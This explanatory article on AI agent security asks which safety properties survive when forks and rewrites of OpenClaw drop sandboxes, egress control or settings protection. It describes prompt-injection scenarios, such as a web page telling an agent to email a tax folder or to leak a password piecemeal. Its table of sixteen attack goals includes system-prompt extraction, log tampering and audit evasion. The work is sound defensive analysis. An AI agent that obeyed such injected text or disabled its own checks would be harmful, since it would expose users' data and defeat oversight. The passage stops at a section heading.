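# Which safety properties survive when an AI agent's security architecture is partly copied

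## How AI agents are protected and how those protections are copied

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model by itself only turns text into more text. The program around it, called the harness, gives it tools, which are functions that read a file, run a shell command, search the web or send an email. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, likewise describes the harness as a control loop around the model. Some agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, mainly write software. Others are personal assistants that run on a user's computer and answer through messaging apps.

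An AI agent with access to a shell and a mailbox can do a lot of damage, so developers surround the model with several protections, each of which prevents some of that damage. But many agents are lighter rewrites, forks (copies of the source code that then develop separately) or hosted editions of another agent, and these tend to keep only some of the original's protections. The reference architecture is the original's full set of protections, with its settings and the assumptions behind them. A partial copy is a product that carries over only some of this architecture. Its users need to know which safety properties survive. A safety property is a statement that a specific bad event never happens, for example that the agent never changes a file outside its workspace.

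### One request, from message to reply

In an example from Pirch and colleagues, a user asks the agent to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, the message arrives at the gateway, a long-running process on the user's machine that connects to Telegram, WhatsApp and similar apps. The harness looks up the conversation so far, any stored memories, such as the user's home town, and the descriptions of the available tools. It puts these in a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message, and sends both the prompt and the message to the model.

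The model returns a tool call, a structured piece of text that names the weather service and the town. The harness parses it, runs the tool and appends the result to the same list of messages, which then goes back to the model. The model now has the forecast, and its next tool call writes the spreadsheet. The rounds continue until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its limit. The gateway then delivers a reply. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes much the same sequence and adds a last step, persistence, in which the harness saves the transcript for later turns. A timer can also start the loop with no user present.

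To open a file or a network connection, the model must send a request to the harness, which carries it out. The harness is therefore a natural place for developers to put checks.

### Where the protections act

| Protection | Point on the path | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Extension loading | Before the request, when someone installs an add-on | Which outside code and instructions enter the agent |
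| Sender check | When a message arrives | Who can start a run |
| Separation of data from instructions | When the harness assembles the context, and again after each tool result | Whether outside text can pass for a command |
| Permission check | Between the model's output and the tool | Which tools run, with which arguments, and whether a person must agree first |
| Sandbox | While the tool runs | Which files and processes the tool can reach |
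| Egress control | When any part of the agent opens a connection | Which outside addresses it can contact |
| Credential storage | Whenever a tool or the model service needs a key | Who can read passwords and access tokens |
| Logging | At every step | Nothing directly; it leaves a record for later |

OpenClaw has some version of most of these. Its sender check works by pairing. According to OpenClaw's security guide as of spring 2026, a stranger who writes to the agent receives a short code, and the gateway ignores the message until the owner approves it. The permission check combines lists of allowed and denied tools with an optional approval gate, where a person or a separate reviewer must agree before a command runs. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes a design in which the gateway stays on the host machine while the tools run inside a container, an isolated environment with its own view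 of files and processes.

Extensions are either skills or plugins, which carry different risks. A skill is a package of instructions for the model to read, sometimes with scripts. A plugin is code that runs inside the gateway's process, so a sandbox around the tools does not contain it. OpenClaw tells users to treat plugins as trusted code. To separate data from instructions, the harness wraps fetched text in markers that label it external and untrusted. It also strips character sequences that some models would read as the start of a new speaker's turn.

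### Prompt injection, and what a guarantee is

The weather page might contain a line telling AI assistants to email the user's tax folder to a stranger. The harness appends the page to the message list, and the model may treat the line as an instruction and call the email tool. In this attack, called prompt injection, an attacker places text in a document, message or tool result so that the model follows it as an instruction. The sender check doesn't stop the attack here, because the agent's rightful owner sent the original message.

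Pirch and colleagues compare this with an older problem in computing. Ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory, which let attackers insert code disguised as data. Operating systems now mark some regions of memory as data, which the processor will not execute. Language models have no equivalent. They receive instructions and data as the same kind of text, and Pirch and colleagues know of no widely adopted way to keep the two apart.

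Developers train models to ignore malicious instructions, and harnesses add warnings to the system prompt. These measures make a model more likely to ignore an attack but don't guarantee it, and their effect varies with the model, the wording of the attack and the rest of the context. Pirch and colleagues point out that written security rules work only if the model follows them, so later text can override them. OpenClaw calls its system-prompt rules "soft guidance only".

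A guarantee is a safety property that code outside the model enforces, so it holds even after an injection succeeds. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes such a mechanism for Claude Code. The user defines which files and network domains shell commands may access, and the operating system applies those limits to every command and any process it starts. If an injection causes the model to run a command that reads a tax folder outside the permitted files, the read fails.

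Guarantees enforced by code can be very narrow, though. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a keyword filter in the web interface of KimiClaw, Moonshot AI's hosted edition of OpenClaw. The interface refuses to send a user's message if it contains certain terms, such as the path of a system password file. This guarantee covers only user messages that contain those exact terms. As described, the filter does not check web pages that a tool fetches later. A model's judgement can apply to a wider range of cases. For example, a model might refuse to send a harmful email to a permitted address, which a list of permitted addresses cannot block.

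Guarantees and tendencies can be lost separately when an agent's protections are copied. A developer who switches to a cheaper model keeps every guarantee but may lose much of the tendency to follow the rules, which is why OpenClaw advises against small models for agents with tools. If a developer copies the prompt files but drops the checks, only the tendency remains, and the loss is easy to miss because the rules are still there in writing.

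### OpenClaw as the reference

OpenClaw is the most copied agent design. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025, and by August 26, 2026 its repository had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. The fork count is a rough measure of copying, because people also fork a repository to propose a change. Companies also copy the design. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) says proprietary agents are frequently inspired by or forked from projects like OpenClaw, and OpenClaw's blog lists Microsoft Autopilot among the products built on OpenClaw.

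None of this makes OpenClaw secure. By May 2026, Pirch and colleagues had counted more than 100 entries for it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, five of them critical. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw's creator replies that well-known projects attract more reports and that many are worthless. Of 1,309 advisories between January 10 and April 30, 2026, the project closed 746 as invalid. This is a fair objection to raw counts, but the project also published 535 of the advisories. According to a summary in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a later audit by the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none critical, and the project repaired the actionable ones.

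Here, "reference" means only the system a copy is compared with. A copy can be stricter than the original. In attack tests by Pirch and colleagues, some copies blocked attacks that OpenClaw let through. OpenClaw also changes over time, so any comparison needs to give a version or date for both systems. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that version 2.0, released in August 2026, moved sessions into a database and added shared cloud sessions.

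### The kinds of copy

Pirch and colleagues sort OpenClaw-style agents into four groups:

- **Vanilla variants** aim for broad functionality and ease of use. OpenClaw itself is the example.
- **Security variants** give up features for tighter limits. IronClaw, a rewrite in the Rust programming language, runs tools inside WebAssembly, a format that lets the harness control what a piece of code can reach.
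- **Minimalistic variants** try to stay small enough for a person to read. Nanobot, written in Python, had a core loop of under 6,000 lines in May 2026.
- **Wrapper variants** put an existing agent inside a restricted environment. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs an unmodified OpenClaw in a container and filters its network traffic.

Small code is easier to audit, but Pirch and colleagues warn that it does not isolate anything by itself. It may also grow. According to the community guide *Lightweight Variants*, by October 2026 the Nanobot project had added a web interface and multi-agent workflows to its description and dropped its early claim of 4,000 lines.

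IronClaw and Nanobot are two of many reimplementations. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) lists OpenClaw-like agents in Rust, Go, Python and TypeScript, including one for older phones. *Lightweight Variants* describes each project it covers as an independent codebase with its own security model, and none of them runs OpenClaw's skills, plugins or configuration file unchanged. Their developers reuse an idea of how an agent should work but have to rebuild every protection.

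A fork copies the original's code, including its protections, and its maintainers then have to keep up with the original's fixes. CoderClaw may be a fork of OpenClaw, because its *Agent Loop* closely follows OpenClaw's description of the loop, with the name changed.

Companies also package editions of OpenClaw for customers. Wang and colleagues describe KimiClaw, MiniMax's MaxClaw and Volcano Engine's ArkClaw, which run in the cloud, and Zhipu AI's AutoClaw, which turns OpenClaw into an ordinary desktop installation. Tencent's QClaw lets people control their computer through the messaging app WeChat. These editions may keep most of OpenClaw's code, but they change who runs the machine, who picks the settings and how messages reach the agent. KimiClaw, for example, places a web terminal and a file-transfer service between the user and OpenClaw.

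### What a copy can lose

The most obvious loss is a **component** that the copy leaves out. Pirch and colleagues report that OpenClaw has partial controls over what each tool or skill may do, and that Nanobot has none. Sometimes the hardware can't support a component. MimiClaw, an agent written in C for a cheap microcontroller, runs without an operating system, so it can't use an operating-system sandbox.

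A protection can also be present but have lost **coverage**, meaning that some of the actions it should check no longer pass through it. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every access be checked. OpenClaw itself did not meet this requirement. One of its tools lets the model edit the agent's settings, and a guard blocked changes to the settings on a list. Developers maintained the list by hand, and it did not keep up as settings were added. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, a public vulnerability notice, a deceived model could then change sensitive settings, including some that affect command execution. Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list with an allowlist, which names the settings the model may change and refuses all others. A fork from before that release still has a settings guard, so a feature checklist would count the protection as present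 even if the guard misses sensitive settings.

IronClaw's WebAssembly sandbox has a similar gap. It confines the tools that the harness calls directly, but not those the harness reaches through separate servers over the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents.

The third thing lost in copying is the **default setting**. OpenClaw's sandbox is off until the operator turns it on, and *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of a news report, gives the same default for version 2.0's new sandbox for untrusted code. A copy can also loosen a strict default. OpenClaw's sandbox containers have no network access unless someone grants it, so installing software packages inside them fails by default. A developer can fix this by enabling network access in one line of configuration, but doing so removes a limit on where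 stolen data can go.

Last, a copy can lose the **assumption** that a protection depends on. OpenClaw's network router, Proxyline, sends the agent's ordinary traffic to a proxy, an intermediary server that decides which addresses to block. According to OpenClaw's security roadmap, only the proxy enforces those decisions, and the operator has to supply it. A copy that includes the router but no proxy policy therefore does not block any addresses.

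A larger assumption in OpenClaw's security guide is that each gateway has one trusted operator, or one group whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them, even if their conversation histories are separate. This is reasonable for one person with a laptop. But if a company puts the same software behind a chat channel for a few hundred customers, any of them can steer the agent towards files and credentials that belong to the others, even though the code is identical to the code on the laptop.

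## How a safety property depends on several components

Most safety properties depend on more than one protection, so a list of a copy's features does not show which properties it keeps. A logical formula for each property does. Consider an agent with three protections:

- **F**, a file sandbox: the agent's tools can read and write files in a workspace folder and nowhere else.
- **N**, egress control: the agent's tools can contact only the addresses on an allowlist.
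- **T**, protection of the security settings: nothing the agent does can change or switch off F or N.

Each letter is true if the agent has that protection in working order and false if it doesn't. Suppose the user's secrets, such as passwords and tax records, lie outside the workspace. Two safety properties then have these formulas:

- Secrets do not leave the machine: **T and (F or N)**
- The agent does not change outside files: **T and F**

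To steal a tax record through prompt injection, an attacker has to make the agent read the file and then send its contents somewhere. F blocks the reading and N blocks the sending. The formula has an "or" because blocking either step is enough. Changing a file takes only one step, which only F blocks. T appears in both formulas because an attacker could otherwise make the agent edit its own settings and switch off the other protections first.

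The same method works for other properties, by listing every route to the bad event and the steps along each route. A check on any step closes that route, so "or" joins the checks along a route. The property holds only if every route is closed, so "and" joins the conditions for closing each route.

If the formula is false, the secrets could leak, because nothing outside the model prevents it and the user has to rely on the model to recognise the attack.

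### What the formulas assume

A copy can break these formulas without removing any of the three protections, because the formulas rest on some assumptions about everything else.

One assumption is that the secrets exist only in outside files. If a password is also in the agent's memory or in an earlier message, the attacker can skip the reading step, and the formula for that password becomes "T and N".

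Another assumption is that no attacker can read what is sent to an allowed address. This is false if the allowlist includes a public code-hosting site, because an attacker can open an account there.

F has to cover both reading and writing. A sandbox that restricts only writing protects outside files from changes but doesn't stop the agent from reading secrets. For such a sandbox, it's better to split F into two letters, one for reading and one for writing.

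Here, "leave the machine" means that secrets reach someone other than the user and the company that runs the model. The definition excludes that company because many agents send it everything the model reads, so data literally leaves the machine all the time. A hosted edition needs a different definition because the agent's files are on the provider's computers from the start.

### Dropping one component at a time

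Setting the letter for each missing component to false shows which properties a copy loses. Without F, the formula for secrets becomes "T and N", which is still true, so egress control still keeps the secrets in, but the formula for outside files becomes false. Both properties survive without N, but neither survives without T, even if the copy has its sandbox and egress control switched on.

The list of properties is too short to show why egress control is needed. The workspace may hold a client's source code or a draft contract, which the agent has to read to do its job, and F does not stop these files from leaving. The property "workspace files go only to allowed addresses" has the formula "T and N", so a copy without N loses it.

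| Protections in the copy | Secrets stay on the machine | Outside files stay unchanged | Workspace files go only to allowed addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, N and T | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| N and T | Yes, through N alone | No | Yes |
| F and T | Yes, through F alone | Yes | No |
| F and N | No | No | No |
| T | No | No | No |

Two omissions can also remove a protection that would survive either one alone. A copy without N still protects the secrets, but only through F. If someone forks that copy and removes F to make installation easier, the secrets have no protection. Reliability engineers look for "minimal cut sets", the smallest groups of components whose joint loss defeats a system. For the secrets, these are T alone, and F together with N. A reviewer who tests the loss of one component at a time will find that the secrets depend on T, but will miss that losing both F and N exposes them.

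The formulas also treat the three letters as independent, but in a real agent one may depend on another. Suppose the settings file lies outside the workspace, and only the sandbox stops the agent from editing it. Then T depends on F. A developer who drops the sandbox loses both, and the agent could turn off the egress control meant to protect the secrets with a single edit to that file. A reviewer therefore has to check what enforces T before using the table.

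### The reference monitor

The conditions for a protection to count as "in working order" predate AI agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) focused on malicious users who have legitimate accounts and can write programs. Such a user could get around the operating system's checks by adding to the system or temporarily replacing parts of it.

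Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a running program refers to data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the request with what that program's user may do. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three requirements:

1. It must be tamperproof.
2. The system must always invoke it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can be sure it is correct.

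The systems of the time fell short on each. Their memory protection generally applied to users' programs but not to the operating system, which ran with unrestricted access. The systems also had more than 100,000 instructions, which Anderson considered virtually impossible to validate. In most of them, a service routine could not find out which program had called it, so it could not judge whether the request was legitimate.

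An agent's harness has a similar problem. It often holds the user's full authority and uses it to carry out the model's tool calls. A tool call doesn't reliably show whether the user's message or a stranger's web page prompted it.

In the example, T is the requirement that the checks be tamperproof. F and N both include the requirement that the system always invoke the checks. F is false for the tools that IronClaw reaches through separate servers, even though IronClaw's sandbox works. The third requirement has no letter, but it gives people a reason to believe that the conditions the letters stand for are true.

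Anderson's size requirement applies to the mechanism that does the checking, so a minimal agent without one doesn't meet the requirement, however short its code. A large harness could meet it with a small, separate checker.

Anderson also warned that the mechanism is not a complete security system. It confines running programs, but it still needs correct rules about who may do what and a way to identify users. If a copy includes a flawless egress control and a carelessly written allowlist, the control will enforce any mistakes in the list.

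Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned the second requirement into a general design principle, complete mediation. The principle covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also requires scepticism about systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the user's permissions may have changed since. An agent with an "always allow" button reuses checks in this way.

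Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, is to base decisions on permission rather than exclusion. OpenClaw followed this principle when it switched to an allowlist for its settings.

In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) found that least privilege, giving each program only the access it needs, had become a staple of security practice, but that simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". Those two principles are close to the second and third of Anderson's requirements, so a developer who copies common practice may well leave them out.

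### Removing behaviours and removing checks

A lighter copy usually does less than the original. Whether that makes it safer depends on what the developer removed and on the kind of safety property.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe one run of a system as a trace, meaning the sequence of states that the system passes through. The system itself is the set S of all its possible traces. A trace property is a set P of acceptable traces, and the system has the property if all its traces are acceptable:

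S ⊆ P

One of their examples is the property that a system never writes to the network after it has read a file. It resembles the secrets property but is stricter. It is also a safety property in their technical sense, because an observer can detect a violation after a finite number of steps and nothing that happens later can undo it.

Suppose a copy S′ can do only some of what the original S can do, so S′ ⊆ S. Since every trace of S is acceptable, every trace of S′ is too. Removing behaviours therefore preserves every trace property, including every safety property of this kind.

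A check rules out certain traces, so removing it makes more traces possible, and some of these may be unacceptable. For example, a file sandbox rules out every trace in which a tool opens a file outside the sandbox, and removing the sandbox makes those traces possible again.

Many copies remove both capabilities and restrictions. If a developer drops the calendar tool and the sandbox, the copy loses some of the original's possible behaviours and gains new ones. Neither system's set of traces contains the other's, so the argument for the original's safety does not carry over, and the copy needs a new one. Leaving out a feature may not remove the behaviour it allowed, since an agent with a shell can often do the same thing another way.

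Some secrecy properties can fail even when a developer only removes behaviours. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a developer removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret.

Generalized noninterference, a well-known property of this type, divides events into "high" ones, which are secret, and "low" ones, which outsiders can see. In a formulation that Clarkson and Schneider take from the computer scientist John McLean, for any two traces t₁ and t₂ in a system, the system must also contain a trace t₃ with the high inputs of t₁ and the low events of t₂. Whatever an outsider sees is then compatible with every possible secret input.

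Imagine an agent that sends dummy network requests and delays some real ones, so that someone watching the network can't tell whether it is handling a confidential file. In any given minute there are four possible traces:

| | Observer sees no traffic | Observer sees traffic |
|---|---|---|
| **No confidential file** | Possible | Possible, a dummy request |
| **Confidential file** | Possible, a delayed request | Possible |

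The property holds because all four combinations of file or no file and traffic or no traffic exist. A developer who finds the dummy requests and delays wasteful might remove them. That would leave two traces, one with no file and no traffic and one with a file and traffic. If the first is t₁ and the second is t₂, the property requires a trace with no file but with traffic, which no longer exists. The observer can now tell from the network traffic whether there is a file, even though the developer only removed behaviours.

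Whether a trace satisfies generalized noninterference depends on which other traces exist, so it is not a property of individual traces. Clarkson and Schneider call a property of a whole set of traces a hyperproperty. McLean's narrower framework describes secrecy through rules for combining two traces into a third. Halpern and Petride (2006), in *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions*, proved that this framework cannot express a secrecy property called nondeducibility on strategies.

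Generalized noninterference is also weaker than it may sound, because it requires only that each combination be possible, not likely. If the agent sent a dummy request once a year, the property would hold, but the observer could guess correctly almost every time.

Other secrecy properties survive the removal of behaviours. One is observational determinism, which requires that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. A violation is a pair of runs that start out looking the same and later look different, and deleting runs cannot create such a pair. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every "safety hyperproperty", meaning one whose violation shows up in a finite set of partial runs, also survives the removal of behaviours. But observational determinism rules out randomness that outsiders can see. Language models usually choose their words partly at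 random, so an agent that writes to outsiders will seldom satisfy it.

Some violations only show up across several runs. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that splits a secret into k shares, so that anyone with all k can reconstruct it. The system could reveal a different share in each run without any single run looking wrong. Similarly, an injected instruction could make an agent send out a password a few characters at a time over several sessions. A filter that checks each session for whole passwords would miss this. A copy that keeps the filter but drops the shared record of past sessions can no longer detect the leak.

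### Why layers do not simply multiply

So far we have treated each protection as either working or not. Some protections, such as a filter that detects prompt injections or a person who approves commands, work only some of the time, so it makes more sense to give them a miss rate. Developers often stack several of them. Multiplying the miss rates gives the combined rate only if the layers miss attacks independently of each other. In that case, two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 10% × 10% = 1%.

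That is right only if the misses are independent. Let p and q be the two miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between the misses. Then the share of attacks that get past both layers is

P(both miss) = pq + ρ √( p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) )

If two layers miss with probabilities p and q, and their misses have correlation ρ, then by the definition of correlation both miss with probability pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q)). With p = q = 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The two layers jointly miss 1% at a correlation of 0, 5.5% at 0.5, and 10% at 1, where the second layer adds nothing.

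A joint miss rate of 5.5% means that the second layer misses 55% of the attacks that get past the first, although it misses only 10% of attacks overall. An attack that gets past one filter is often unusual in a way that also gets it past the other, particularly if both filters use the same model or learned from the same examples. The correlation can also be negative. If the layers miss entirely different attacks, the joint miss rate is zero and ρ is about −0.11.

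The correlation between layers affects how much protection a copy loses when it drops one. If the layers are independent, removing one raises the share of successful attacks tenfold, from 1% to 10%. At a correlation of 0.5, the share less than doubles, from 5.5% to 10%. Each layer alone misses 10% of attacks in both cases, so the only way to tell the cases apart is to run the same attacks against both layers together.

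Layers can also fail together because they depend on the same component. Suppose that F and N each fail against 1% of attacks, independently of each other, and that T fails against 2%. Multiplying the rates for F and N suggests that secrets leak in 0.01% of attacks. But they also leak whenever T fails, so the actual rate is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0201

or about 2%, which is 200 times as high. Adding another layer that reads the same unprotected settings would barely change this number. Fixing T would.

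Even a correct joint miss rate is only an average over some collection of attacks, and an attacker who can keep trying is not limited to that collection. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63%. At 5.5% per attempt, it would be over 99%. Repeating a request doesn't improve the attacker's chances against a sandbox that covers every file access, because the sandbox refuses the request each time.

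### Graceful degradation

Losing a layer can be acceptable if users know what they still have. *Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) describes a way to specify this. It starts with the set of constraints that a program satisfies under normal conditions and assigns a specification to each subset of them. Fewer constraints give a weaker specification, which permits more behaviour. The specifications form a "relaxation lattice", an ordering in which any two specifications have a closest common one above them and a closest common one below.

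As long as the program can satisfy all the constraints, it meets its preferred specification. If the environment forces it to give some up, it moves down the lattice and permits extra behaviours that are "undesired but tolerated". Herlihy and Wing apply the method to crashed machines, timing problems, conflicts between simultaneous operations, and security breaches, such as a program acquiring capabilities that nobody authorised.

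For the example agent, the constraints are F, N and T. At the top of the lattice, with all three, all the properties in the earlier table hold. One step down there are two different specifications:

- With F and T, the agent may send workspace files anywhere, but secrets stay in and outside files stay unchanged.
- With N and T, the agent may change outside files, but neither secrets nor workspace files go to unapproved addresses.

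The specification that permits everything lies below both. An agent with only T has this specification, as does every agent without T. The eight subsets of the three constraints produce only four different specifications.

Losing either F or N from the full set is therefore graceful, because the protection weakens by an amount that a developer can state in advance and a user can decide whether to tolerate. Losing T is not graceful, because the agent falls from the top of the lattice to the bottom in one step. Partial copying also differs from the failures that Herlihy and Wing had in mind. When a network breaks, the environment forces the weaker specification on the program, perhaps for an hour. In a partial copy, a developer chooses the weaker specification, the change is permanent, and users may not know about it.

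*Robust Self-Configuring Embedded Systems*, a presentation, describes a practical problem with the lattice. It grows exponentially with the number of constraints, and someone has to specify a response for every point in it. Three protections give eight combinations, but eight protections would give 256. Formulas reduce this work because each one includes only the few components its property depends on, and anyone can evaluate it for a particular copy. A developer still has to decide what the agent should do at each point, such as whether it should refuse to open web pages once egress control is missing.

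The example also leaves out the weaker versions of a property that often exist between keeping it and losing it completely. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) presents a method that searches for such versions instead of deleting a requirement. GR(1) is a class of logical specifications for systems that react to their environment. One of the method's operations turns a rule that must always hold into a rule about an eventual response. The paper does not guarantee that the search will find the best weakening.

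This operation could turn the agent's rule "outside files never change" into "if an outside file changes, something eventually restores it". A copy without a sandbox could meet the weaker rule by keeping backups, as long as the agent can't alter them or switch them off. The rule would need a deadline, since no test can show that a file will never be restored. There is no equivalent for secrets, because a backup can't take a tax record back from someone who has already received it.

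## Sandboxes for files and processes

In the formulas above, F stands for a working file sandbox. Developers use the word "sandbox" for two mechanisms: the operating system blocks access to anything outside the workspace, or the agent's code checks each file path before opening the file. The two can look identical in a settings file, but a copy that replaces operating-system enforcement with a path check loses most of the protection that F stands for.

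### How a container confines a tool call

Suppose an injected instruction makes the model call the shell tool with a command that prints a tax record from the user's home folder. If the operator has switched on OpenClaw's container sandbox, the following happens:

1. The harness parses the tool call and checks that this session may use the shell tool at all.
2. The harness asks Docker, a program that manages containers, to run the command inside a container built from a minimal Linux image.
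3. The kernel, the core of the operating system, starts the command as a process with its own namespaces. A namespace is a private view of one kind of resource. This process has its own file tree, its own list of running processes and its own network interfaces.
4. The command asks the kernel to open the tax record. The kernel looks for the path in the container's file tree, where the user's home folder doesn't exist, and returns an error.
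5. The harness adds the error message to the context as the tool's result.

The wording of the attack makes no difference in step 4, because the kernel acts only on the final request to open a file. If the command starts a script and the script starts another program, both stay in the same container. This comes close to complete mediation. As Pirch and colleagues point out, almost every attempt to read stored data on a Unix-like system goes through one system call (a request from a program to the kernel).

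Besides its separate file tree, the container has read-only system files, no network and none of the special powers that Linux gives administrators, according to *Configuration*, OpenClaw's reference page for its settings. The settings on that page cap the container at 256 processes and one gigabyte of memory, so a runaway command can't exhaust the machine. But a container shares the host's kernel, and a bug in that kernel could let a process escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which leaves less shared code to attack.

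By default, the tools in OpenClaw's container work in a separate folder instead of the agent's real workspace. The operator can share the real workspace with the container as read-only or read-write. Useful work on existing files usually needs read-write access, which also lets an injected command change anything in the workspace.

### What a path check does instead

With a path check, the harness confirms that the path lies inside the workspace, then opens the file itself with all the user's rights. The check takes a few lines of code, works on any operating system and doesn't need Docker, so it suits a lightweight copy.

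A path check protects much less, though, because it covers only the tools that call it. If the agent also has a shell, the model can read the same tax record with a shell command without triggering the check.

The check also examines only a path's name, which may not show where the path leads. A symbolic link is a file system entry that redirects to another location, so a path inside the workspace can lead to a password file elsewhere. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories for OpenClaw. In eight of those for its file and process tools, a path could lead outside its intended folder because the code checked it before resolving links.

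Path checks can still be adequate if the agent has no shell or plugins and no other program can write to the workspace. A careful check on every file tool then covers every file access.

A developer also has to decide how much of the agent to put inside an operating-system sandbox. OpenClaw confines the tools and leaves the gateway on the host. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's shell sandbox does not cover the built-in file tools, separate tool servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). Someone who copies only that sandbox would confine a shell command that prints a file, but not the built-in tool that reads the same file. Docker can run a whole agent inside a virtual machine with access to the current working directory, if the user requests it. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in one container.

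| Mechanism copied alone | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Path check in the file tools | Those tools stay in the workspace, if nothing else can change the folder during the check | Shell commands, scripts, plugins |
| Container around the tools | Tools inside it can't reach host files or processes that the operator hasn't shared | The gateway, plugins, and any tool that runs on the host |
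| Container or virtual machine around the whole agent | The harness and its plugins can't reach unshared host files either | Everything inside, such as memory, logs and other users' messages |

In the earlier formulas, a container supplies F but only part of T, the protection of the settings. The settings file is outside the container, so a confined shell command can't edit it. But OpenClaw also has a tool that lets the model edit the settings, and that tool runs on the host. OpenClaw's default tool policy denies the tool to sandboxed sessions, so a copy needs the policy as well as the container.

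### Four agents and sixteen attacks

Pirch and colleagues ran the most informative comparison of these designs. They took the most popular project from each of their four groups, which were OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. They mostly kept the recommended default settings but made one important exception by switching on Nanobot's sandbox, as the project's documentation recommends. The sandbox works only on Linux, so Nanobot's developers leave it off by default to stay compatible with Windows and macOS.

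Each agent ran in its own virtual machine. Before every run, the researchers restored the machine to a snapshot of a clean installation, so nothing from an earlier attack could affect the next one. To decide whether an attack had worked, they used eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, to watch for events such as a write to a protected file, rather than relying on the agent's replies. The monitor also followed child processes and containers so that an agent couldn't carry out an attack through a subprocess unrecorded.

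The main test used Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. An attack counted as successful if it reached its goal at least once in up to three trials, so the results show whether an attack is possible but not how often it succeeds.

The attacker knows the agent's source code and default settings but has no direct access to the machine. In eleven of the attacks, the attacker is someone who can already message the agent. The other five use a malicious skill.

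| Attacker's goal | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool interface** | | | | |
| Inject a command through a file the agent reads | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Download and run further code | Yes | n/a | Yes | Yes |
| **Separation of users and skills** | | | | |
| Read another user's data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change another user's data | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
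| Read another skill's data | Yes | n/a | Yes | Yes |
| Overwrite the agent's memory | Yes | n/a | Yes | Yes |
| List other users' accounts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Sandboxing** | | | | |
| Overwrite the agent's own code | Yes | No | No | No |
| Extract the system prompt | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Read secrets from environment variables | Yes | No | No | No |
| Take credentials from the home folder | Yes | No | No | No |
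| Change the agent's configuration | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Network** | | | | |
| Message an outside account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch an arbitrary web address | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Logging** | | | | |
| Tamper with logs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evade the security audit | Yes | n/a | n/a | Yes |
| **Successful attacks** | **16** | **7** | **7** | **11** |

*"Yes" means the attack succeeded; "n/a" means it did not apply to that agent.*

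Seven of the 12 attacks that could be tried on IronClaw worked, as did seven of the 15 that could be tried on Nanobot. Four other attacks did not apply to IronClaw, and one did not apply to Nanobot. Nanobot was tested with its sandbox on, but the sandbox is off by default. Pirch and colleagues report no run with it off, so it is unknown how many attacks would work on a default installation.

Nanobot is still the closest example in this experiment to an agent that copies only the sandbox. In an inventory of nine protections, Pirch and colleagues list little for it besides a partial sandbox and a small core. It blocked all five attacks in the sandboxing group. But a malicious skill could still download and run code, read another skill's data and overwrite the agent's memory, and the agent would still contact outside accounts and addresses. This matches the formula for F without N, in which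 the host's files are safe but anything in the workspace can be sent out.

NemoClaw is OpenClaw with a wrapper around it. The wrapper stopped five attacks that worked on plain OpenClaw. Four were in the sandboxing group, and the fifth was the web request, which NemoClaw's egress control blocked. The other eleven still worked. Most of their targets, such as memory, logs and other users' messages, are inside the wrapper along with the attacker. The researchers reached NemoClaw through Telegram and the other agents through the Matrix messaging system, so the wrapper was not the only difference between the two tests.

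IronClaw's one failure in the sandboxing group may matter more than a single "Yes" suggests, because the attack removes T by changing the agent's configuration to disable security measures. An attacker who did this first might then succeed with some attacks that the sandbox had blocked. Pirch and colleagues tested only the most direct attacks, not such chains.

Some of the sixteen goals are also things an assistant is supposed to do. Many users want an agent that can open any web page or message a new contact. Whether a "Yes" in the network rows is a flaw depends on what the operator meant to allow.

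### Why cross-user theft worked everywhere

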